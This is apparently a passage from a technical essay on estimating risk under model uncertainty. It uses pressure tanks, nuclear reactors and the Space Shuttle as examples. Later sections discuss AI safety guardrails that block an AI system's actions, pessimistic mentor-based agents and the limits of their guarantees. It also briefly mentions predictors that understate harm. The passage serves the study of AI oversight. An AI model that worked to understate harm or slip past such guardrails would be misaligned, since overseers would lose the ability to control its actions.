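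In March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment. The fuel in three reactors melted. The Lewis report had included earthquakes, tsunamis and massive electrical failures in its list of shared causes, so analysts could have imagined such an accident. The plant's designers had considered tsunamis but prepared for a much smaller one. Including tsunamis in a list of scenarios does little good if the analyst gives large ones too low a probability.

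### Comparing the record with the estimate

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The usual count of severe core melts is five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima. The table compares rounded counts with the 1975 estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

| What is in the count | Reactor-years | Number | Observed rate | Number expected from the 1975 estimate |
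|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, US | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Melted cores, world | 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| Accidents, world | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | At most 1 |

The US record is consistent with the estimate, which gives a 22% chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record fits less well, since the chance of five or more melts would be about 0.4% if cores melted independently at the estimated rate. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so they were not independent. If we count accidents instead of melted cores, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The worldwide record is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the 1975 estimate was too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three to five.

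People disagree about whether all these reactors belong in one count. The NRC's 1975 study argued against multiplying its figure by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, on the grounds that later reactors would be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. Reactors of the same age also differ. Lewis and colleagues noted that the study's team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shut-off that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, and many of the others lacked it. Chernobyl's design, which no Western country built, differed far more.

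On the other hand, engineers make changes after every accident, so someone can always argue that the last one no longer counts. If everyone accepted that argument, the count would always be zero. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without a core melt, but even if the rate were 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in that time.

Which accidents to count depends on the question. Chernobyl is weak evidence of how often a new reactor of a different design will melt down. But someone deciding how far to trust the new reactor's risk analysis should still consider past accidents, because analysts use much the same methods as before, and a safer design doesn't make them less likely to overlook ways a reactor could fail.

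### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost two shuttles with their crews. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the first loss, of *Challenger* in 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly three centuries and expected to lose only one.

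The observed rate was 1 in 68, with two losses in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been 39% if the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been. This evidence is much clearer than the reactor record because the estimates differed by a factor of a thousand and the failures were common enough to count.

Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had since learned to re-estimate the risk of earlier flights. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights to 1 in 90 for the last, so even the engineers' figure was probably much too low for the early flights. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the 24 flights before *Challenger*, there was only an 8% chance that all would return safely, so either NASA had been lucky or the later analysis was somewhat pessimistic.

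Both losses came from dangers that had been seen before. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed on *Challenger*. Foam had often broken off the fuel tank before a piece punctured the wing of *Columbia* in 2003. Managers had treated the safe return of damaged shuttles as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

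An analyst can use an incident log to help estimate how much is still missing from a model. Suppose the owner of a large fleet of tanks has recorded 50 incidents and sorted them by cause, and 10 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next incident will have a cause not yet in the log is about 10 in 50, or 20%. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

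To see why it works, take one incident out of the log at random and ask whether its kind appears among the other 49. It doesn't if the incident is one of the 10 that occurred once, so the chance that it would have been a surprise is 10 in 50. More formally, let $p_k$ be the probability that an incident is of kind $k$, and let $N_1$ be the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ independent incidents. Then

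$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the $n$-th incident is of a kind not seen in the first $n-1$. We do not need to know how many kinds there are.

The estimate depends on how the owner sorts the incidents. If "valve stuck" is one kind, it may have occurred a dozen times, but if "valve stuck by rust" and "valve stuck by ice" are separate kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once. The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, which won't hold if the owner buys a new type of tank. 50 incidents is also a small sample, so the true figure could easily be several percentage points away from 20%.

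A new kind of incident may also be harmless. Suppose the 50 incidents come from 1,000 tanks over ten years, or 0.005 incidents per tank-year. New kinds then occur about 0.001 times per tank-year, an estimate based on the log. If we guess that one in ten of them causes a rupture, they would add 0.0001 ruptures per tank-year and double the model's rupture rate.

Samples of severe accidents are too small for the method to give a reliable estimate. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had different causes, as did the two Shuttle losses, so the method gives a 100% chance that the next accident in either series would be of a new kind. Though that figure is unreliable, the lack of repeated causes is a reason to doubt that fixing the causes of past accidents removes most of the risk.

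### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analyst can also estimate the missing part without any list of incidents, by asking how likely the whole analysis is to be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If $q$ is the probability that the argument is sound, the full probability of the catastrophe is

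$$q \times P(\text{catastrophe if sound}) + (1-q) \times P(\text{catastrophe if flawed})$$

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the tank model is badly wrong, and that in that case the tank would rupture once in 100 years. The expected rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0002 \text{ a year}$$

which is double the model's figure. Improving the tank within the model now helps less than it seems to. Even if new valves cut the calculated rate to one in a million years, the total would stay above one in 10,000 unless the valves also helped in the cases where the model is wrong.

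The lower the calculated risk, the more it matters that the argument behind it could be flawed. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. For a calculated risk of 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

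To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. The background theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its heat before anyone knew about radioactivity. The model can be too narrow even though the theory is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one type of lithium. The calculation can also contain a mistake. Studies of hospital records suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and lives are at stake. Another study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

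### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues apply the method to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

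That argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, over a million times the calculated risk. It did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year.

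This is good evidence that experts can miss flaws in safety arguments. But the corrected limit was lower than the original, so the flaw hadn't concealed a danger. The total risk depends on how often a flaw in the argument coincides with a real catastrophe, and most flaws probably don't.

Physicists made a layered safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out a fast-growing black hole. Ord and colleagues thought this structure made the case much stronger, since each layer could still hold if the one before it failed. But if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance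 of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good argument for a figure that low.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who wrote that safety case mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk. A calculation may well produce such a number, but it makes no sense as a degree of belief, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

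### Are the added terms just guesses?

Ord and colleagues concede that both factors in the second term are very hard to estimate, and that people have "very little idea" of the chance of disaster given a flawed argument. In the tank example, if the rupture rate under a wrong model is once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the total is 0.00011 a year, barely above the model's own figure. If the rate stays at once in 100 years but the chance of a wrong model rises from 1% to 10%, the total is 0.0011, ten times as much. An owner could get almost any total between these two by choosing suitable guesses.

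One defence is that leaving the term out is also a guess, since it assumes the term is zero, which is certainly wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risks including AI, adds that decision-makers who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. They point out that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

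Another worry is that the method would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. One reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This argument works for pencils but helps less with a new technology, where people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

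The defence shows that a very low calculated risk is not believable by itself. It doesn't make the corrected number reliable, and an owner who reports "0.0002 a year" should say that half of that figure comes from judgment. The accuracy of past estimates can constrain that judgment a little. The reactor record suggests that a careful analysis can be wrong by perhaps a factor of five, and the Shuttle managers' figure shows that an estimate made without careful analysis can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

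To reduce the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. But analysts who trained together and read the same accident reports may overlook the same scenario, just as the tank's valve and alarm both fail if their shared power supply does.

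## Doubt about the model itself: one distribution or a set

An analyst may have two models of the pressure tank and no way to tell which is right. In one, the valve and the operator fail independently, and the tank ruptures once in 10,000 years. In the other, a failed sensor makes both fail, and the tank ruptures once in 1,000 years. The analyst can give each model a probability and average the results, as Ord and colleagues do with sound and flawed analyses. Or the analyst can keep both models and report either the range of results or the worst one.

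Someone who gives the dead-sensor model a 10% probability gets an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.00019 \text{ a year}$$

This is just inside the specification's limit of 2 in 10,000. With a probability of 12%, the average would be about 0.00021, which is over the limit. The tank meets the specification only if the analyst's probability is below one in nine, but nothing in the tank's records supports an estimate that precise.

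A range needs no such figure. If the valve fails with probability $P(V)$ and the operator with probability $P(O)$, the laws of probability alone require that

$$\max\big(0,\; P(V) + P(O) - 1\big) \;\le\; P(V \text{ and } O) \;\le\; \min\big(P(V),\, P(O)\big)$$

If the individual chances of failure are 0.01 and 0.1, the chance that both fail lies between 0 and 0.01. This gives the range of rupture rates found earlier, from zero to one every 1,000 years. The tank doesn't pass, because the top of the range is five times the limit.

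### What averaging does well

Averaging leads to usable decisions. Suppose a rupture costs £10 million, and a burst disc that would prevent every rupture costs £3,000 a year. The owner could also trace the wiring before deciding. The table shows the expected yearly cost, excluding the cost of tracing.

| Choice | Independent failures | Dead sensor | Average, with 10% on the dead sensor | Worst case |
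|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disc | £1,000 | £10,000 | £1,900 | £10,000 |
| Disc | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Trace the wiring, fit a disc only if needed | £1,000 | £3,000 | £1,200 | £3,000 |

Averaging lets the owner put a price on information. Tracing the wiring cuts the expected cost from £1,900 to £1,200, so it is worth up to £700 for each year the tank runs. The worst-case rule gives the owner no reason to trace the wiring, because the worst case is £3,000 either way. This is a serious fault, since an hour spent tracing the wiring would probably settle the question.

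Averaging also keeps separate decisions consistent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses bets on an urn with an unknown mix of balls, where people tend to behave in ways that no single probability can explain. Suppose a buyer thinks only that the chance of drawing red is between 40% and 60%. Under the worst-case rule, they will pay at most £40 for a ticket that pays £100 on red, and at most £40 for one that pays £100 on any other colour. If the tickets are offered one at a time for £45 each, the buyer will refuse both, although the pair costs £90 and always pays £100. A buyer with a single probability would always buy at least one of them.

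Defenders of sets can correctly reply that anyone who considers the two tickets together will buy both, but organisations often make such decisions separately, in different departments or different years.

### What a set computes

The best argument for a set is that it doesn't hide what we don't know. A reader who sees only "0.00019 a year" can't tell that part of the figure came from maintenance records and the rest from a guess. The range from 0 to 0.001 follows from the failure rates without any guess about the wiring.

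A *probability box* does the same for a quantity with many possible values. It consists of two curves that enclose the unknown distribution $F(x)$, the chance that the quantity is at most $x$:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le F(x) \le \overline{F}(x)$$

Suppose an engineer knows only that the peak pressure in an overpressure event, with nothing open to relieve it, is between 8 and 14 bar and averages 9. The chance of reaching 12 bar, where the wall bursts, is then between zero and 1 in 4. If more than a quarter of events reached 12 bar, the average would exceed 9 even if all the others peaked at 8. Repeating this calculation for every pressure gives the two curves that form the probability box. The engineer can carry them through the rest of the model to get upper and lower limits on the chance of rupture. Engineers have used probability boxes in work on polluted groundwater, space debris and spacecraft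 navigation.

For a system that changes step by step, the analyst can use an interval Markov decision process, the kind of model that Peper and colleagues built for machines that steer by camera. Each transition has a range of probabilities, and $\mathcal{M}(s,a)$ is the set of all distributions that fit the ranges for state $s$ and action $a$. The lowest chance of rupture that a policy can guarantee is

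$$V_t(s) = \min_a \; \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} m(s')\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

This is the earlier equation for the best policy with a maximum added, so that each action gets the worst probabilities its ranges allow.

The result can be too pessimistic because the calculation uses the worst probabilities for each state separately. Suppose the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000 in one half of the year and 19 times in 1,000 in the other, but nobody knows which half is which. Either way, it sticks 1 time in 100 on average, and the tank ruptures about once in 10,000 years. If an interval model gives both halves the full range, its worst case has the valve sticking 19 times in 1,000 all year, which nearly doubles the rupture rate.

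Sets can take forms other than ranges. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes models that give a guarantee for one recommended action in each state and allow anything to happen after any other action. An operating manual that guarantees safety only if the operator opens the vent would be a model of this kind.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which davidad's plan relied on, combines a worst-case rule with a way to learn from observations. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call its first implementation in a learning agent. The agent's beliefs are a set of elements, each of which gives a policy with return $f$ the score

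$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over possible histories, $\lambda$ is its weight and $b$ is a fixed amount. A policy's value is its lowest score across the elements of the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. The agent can still average over some uncertainties as usual and reserve the set for those where it has no basis for a probability.

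The fixed amount $b$ prevents the agent from abandoning its own plans. Suppose two theories agree that an inspection of the tank has a 50% chance of finding rust, but disagree about the owner's profit (in thousands of pounds):

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rust | 10 | 0 |
| Rust, and the owner repairs the tank | 0 | 10 |
| Rust, and the owner replaces the tank | 4 | 5 |

Before the inspection, planning to repair a rusty tank has an expected profit of 5 under both theories, while planning to replace it has an expected profit of 7 under Theory 1 but only 2.5 under Theory 2. An owner who uses the worst-case rule therefore plans to repair. If the inspector then finds rust and the owner considers only the last two rows, the worst cases are 0 for repair and 4 for replacement, so the owner switches to replacement. An infra-Bayesian owner also counts the expected profit from the "no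 rust" half, carried forward as $b$, which is 5 under Theory 1 and 0 under Theory 2. This keeps the scores the same as before the inspection, and the owner repairs the tank. Some people will find it odd that a profit the owner can no longer make should affect the choice.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a gambling machine with two arms, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. They compared the agent with a Bayesian agent that averaged over risky and safe worlds and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. The table shows the share of runs with a catastrophe and the median expected regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy.

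| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophes | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set protected the agent from a very bad guess about the share of risky worlds, but made it perform considerably worse when nearly all worlds were safe. A Bayesian agent didn't need a good guess to avoid the dangerous arm, though. The reported losses imply that pulling that arm lost 9.6 on average in a risky world and gained 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that had worked out which arm was which would therefore have avoided the dangerous one if it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4%. This makes the test good evidence against overconfident averaging, but only weak evidence against averaging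 in general.

### Width and boundaries

Critics object that sets of distributions are often too wide to settle a decision. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with five options in which an option is eliminated only if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. This criterion eliminates only one of the five. The paper proposes rules that use regret to shorten the list.

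A regret rule works better than the worst-case rule for the tank's owner. Fitting the disc without tracing the wiring could cost £2,000 a year more than the best choice, and leaving it off could cost £7,000 more. Tracing the wiring first reduces both figures to zero, so it is the best option under the regret rule. The worst-case rule's indifference to the wiring is therefore a fault of that rule, not of the set.

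A wide range can also decide some questions. If a regulator accepts one rupture in 500 years, the tank passes however it is wired. If the limit is stricter, the owner can see from the width of the range that the failure records are not enough and somebody has to inspect the wiring. Averaging can give a verdict without an inspection, but here the verdict would depend on a guess about the wiring.

Another objection is that the boundaries of a set need justifying too. The tank's range assumes failure rates of exactly 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the valve's figure comes from 3 failures in 300 demands, the 95% interval for its failure rate extends to 2.9%, which raises the top of the range for ruptures from 0.001 to 0.0029 a year. A 99% interval would raise it further, and choosing between 95% and 99% is a judgment, much like choosing a probability for the dead sensor. Defenders of sets can reply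 that two end points need less justification than a whole distribution. But the worst-case rule uses only the worse end point, so an error there matters more than it would in an average.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to fix the boundaries by a rule. He is concerned with predictions that change what they predict. In his example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will react to the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would each make that figure come true, so a system that picked one would be influencing her future on grounds she never gave it. Heitzig wants it to report the smallest set $C$ for which

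$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \}$$

where $f(C')$ is the probability of success if the system gives the answer $C'$. He proves that such a set always exists. However, it can leave out some of the self-fulfilling answers, so he also defines a larger set that includes them all. Somebody still has to choose between the two definitions.

### A bound on harm from the most cautious plausible theory

One approach uses probabilities to decide which theories to take seriously, then relies on the one that predicts the most harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose this for a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that expert, but the committee's highest estimate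 of harm can't be lower than that expert's, so it is a safe upper limit on the risk.

To prevent far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the guardrail ignores those with too little support. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data, and $\delta$ an acceptable chance of error. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

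$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

The proof depends on how the true theory's probability changes as data arrive. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by $P_{\tau^*}(z)/\bar P(z)$, where $\bar P(z)$ is the average prediction of all the theories. The inverse of the true theory's probability is therefore multiplied by $\bar P(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$. Because $z$ really comes from $\tau^*$, the average of this factor is at most

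$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\, \frac{\bar P(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} = \sum_z \bar P(z) = 1$$

A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is enough to keep it in the set.

Suppose the tank has a dead sensor, and the analyst gave that theory a 10% probability at the start. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005. The guardrail then keeps both theories and reports an upper limit of 1 rupture in 1,000 years, about five times the average weighted by the analyst's probabilities. If the wiring is sound instead, the operator will one day open the vent after the valve has stuck. This is impossible under the dead-sensor theory, so the guardrail drops that theory and the limit falls to 1 in 10,000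 years. The set narrows as evidence comes in, which partly answers the complaint about width.

When observations are independent and come from a fixed source, a single cautious theory is enough, the one with the highest product of probability and estimated harm. The true theory's probability approaches 1 as data accumulate, so the cautious theory's estimate of harm is eventually at least as high as the true theory's. The user can't tell from this result how much data is enough.

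Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout was too large. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail based on the theorem rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem offers a guarantee that averaging lacks, but the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage.

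### When the true theory is missing

Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. In the experiment, the true theory was always one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. If the tank's wall is corroding and neither theory includes corrosion, the theorem provides no limit. More data may not help, because ordinary years can favour a theory that badly understates the rupture rate, as happened earlier with the two flawed tank theories.

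A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To know that the true theory is on the list, someone has to check that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. I think the argument is right for an AI system that acts in the world at large, but too strong for the tank, where an engineer can trace the wiring and measure the wall. The limit would also hold if a false theory on the list overstated the harm. But the theorem protects only the true theory from dropping out, so data could eliminate the false one.

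A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also makes the set wider. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) considers an agent whose list of candidate programs covers every conceivable environment. In a common scheme of this kind, an environment that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe would start with a probability of about $2^{-1000}$. Under the guardrail's theorem, $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller, and the guardrail would keep so many theories that some would probably predict disaster from any action.

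The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* hands control to a mentor when its expected future reward falls too low. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already combined a mentor with a worst-case rule over a set of world models. A single number sets how pessimistic their agent is. They proved that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an unprecedented event. The agent also eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Having a mentor makes it practical to use a wide set of models, but this requires someone who already knows how to act safely.

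Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) return to a single distribution in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe an AI system trained to predict what a Bayesian would believe given its data, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$. Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

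This guarantee is relative to the Bayesian's beliefs, and the paper leaves open whether those beliefs include the relevant hazards. For the tank, the guarantee would make it likely that the system honestly reports 0.00019 a year, but would not show that the tank's actual rupture rate is close to that figure. LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

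### Small errors in nonlinear models

An analyst might hope that having a theory close to the truth on the list is good enough. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that in nonlinear systems it isn't. In their example, $r$ is the number of fish in a pond as a share of the most it can hold. A forecaster predicts next week's value with the left-hand equation below, while the fish really follow the right-hand one, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

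$$r' = 4r(1-r), \qquad r' = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r(1-r) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\, r\,(1 - 2r^2 + r^3)$$

The two equations' predictions for the next week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values, all close to the true one, through both equations. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. By then the forecaster was giving high probabilities to populations that didn't occur and very low probabilities to those that did. Differences roughly double each week in this system, so an error of 0.005 can grow to more than half the pond's capacity within eight weeks.

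Frigg and colleagues call this the "hawkmoth effect", after the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting state grow. A forecaster can allow for doubt about the starting state by spreading probability over many starting values, but that doesn't help if the equation applied to them is wrong.

The example is consistent with the earlier result that small errors at each step add up to at most $n\epsilon$ over $n$ steps, because $\epsilon$ measures differences in probability, not in predicted population. If one equation predicts exactly 0.500 and another predicts exactly 0.495, they have no outcome in common, so $\epsilon$ is 1. If the population also varies at random each week, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $\epsilon$ is at most about 0.04, and the two forecast probabilities of any event within eight weeks differ by at most about 0.32. Populations in real ponds do vary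 at random, so the effect would often be weaker than in the example. But a bound of 0.32 is too loose to be useful for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed the argument in a series of papers. They say that neither the fish pond example nor the mathematics behind the claim shows a general threat to forecasts such as weather forecasts. One of these papers, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accepts that small changes to a model's structure sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, and asks how common this is.

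A system is *structurally stable* if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its behaviour qualitatively the same. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that the general argument of Frigg and colleagues relies on systems lacking this property. But a system lacks it if even one kind of small change makes a qualitative difference, perhaps only after a very long time, so its absence doesn't show that a typical modelling error ruins next month's forecast.

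The 2014 claim that a nonlinear model's forecasts are compromised if it has "only the slightest" structural error is too broad. If the fish in the 2014 example breed half as fast, the right-hand side of each equation halves. The equations are still nonlinear and still differ in structure, but from any starting stock between empty and full, both populations now settle at exactly half the pond's capacity. The wrong equation therefore gives the correct long-run population.

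Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject Winsberg's criticisms but claim only that structural error limits a model's ability to give useful probabilities *if* the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open which real models have such dynamics. Weather forecasters are well calibrated even though all their models contain structural errors, so such errors don't always ruin short-range forecasts, at least where forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day. Climate forecasts for decades ahead have no comparable track record.

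A risk analyst can look for this sensitivity without knowing the true equations, by making small changes to the model's structure and recalculating the risk. The analyst shouldn't rely on an estimate that changes a great deal, and one that barely changes may still be sensitive to changes the analyst didn't try.

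## Models used to choose actions

The tank's owner can also use a model to decide how to run the tank, for example how often to service the valve or what pressure to keep. These decisions can put the tank in conditions that its records don't cover. A model that has predicted well for years may then predict badly because the owner acted on its predictions.

### Two models that fit the same records

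Suppose the records of a large fleet show that technicians service 20% of the relief valves each year. Serviced valves stick on 3% of demands and unserviced valves on 0.5%, which gives the usual average of 1 in 100. An analyst can explain these figures in two ways.

In the first model, servicing disturbs the valve's seal and makes it stick. In the second, a fifth of the valves are rusty, and technicians service exactly those. A rusty valve sticks on 3% of demands after a service and would stick on 15% without one, while a clean valve sticks on 0.5% either way. The records don't mention rust, so both models fit them equally well. But they disagree about what happens if the owner changes the routine:

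| What the owner does | Rupture rate if servicing harms valves | Rupture rate if technicians pick rusty valves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the present routine | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Stops all servicing | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 2,900 years |
| Services every valve | 1 in 3,300 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

The two models agree on the probability of every recorded outcome, so more records of the same kind, scoring rules and calibration checks can't show which model is right. The owner could find out by skipping the service on 300 valves chosen at random and testing each one once on a bench. The first model predicts one or two stuck valves, and the second predicts about ten. Asking the technicians how they choose valves would be cheaper.

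### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where we *see* $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone *makes* $x$ happen. In both valve models, the chance that the valve sticks, given that nobody serviced it, is 0.5%. If the owner stops all servicing, the chance stays at 0.5% in the first model but rises to 3.4% in the second.

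Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define both quantities with a *structural causal model*. It gives each variable a rule,

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{parents of } v_i,\, u_i)$$

where $u_i$ stands for influences from outside the model, which have a probability distribution. To calculate the effect of an action, the analyst replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. For the valves, this means replacing "service the rusty ones" with "service none".

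An analyst can use these models to answer questions at three levels: what we would see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level don't determine all the answers at the next. The exceptions have measure zero, which means that a model picked at random has probability zero of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that observed frequencies alone never determine the effects of every possible action. The data may still determine some of those effects, but an analyst can't tell which ones without knowing something about the causes.

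In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70% to 100% but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody got it, 40% would. Both rates are lower than the current 44%, because the doctors usually choose the right patients.

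A world model trained on past records has the same weakness. It learns $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the outcomes that followed when somebody chose action $a$, but planning requires $P(s' \mid s, do(a))$. The two are equal if the state $s$ includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. For the valves, the state would have to include rust. Even then, the records would contain no unserviced rusty valves, so the model's estimate of how often they stick would be a guess.

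If technicians had missed a few rusty valves, and those had stuck on 15% of demands, the analyst could calculate the effect of stopping all servicing without an experiment:

$$P(\text{stick} \mid do(\text{no service})) = 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.005 = 0.034$$

This is correct if nothing else affects both servicing and sticking. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how technicians work. Knowledge of mechanisms can also replace data altogether. An engineer with the wiring diagram can work out what cutting the sensor cable would do, even if nobody has ever cut one.

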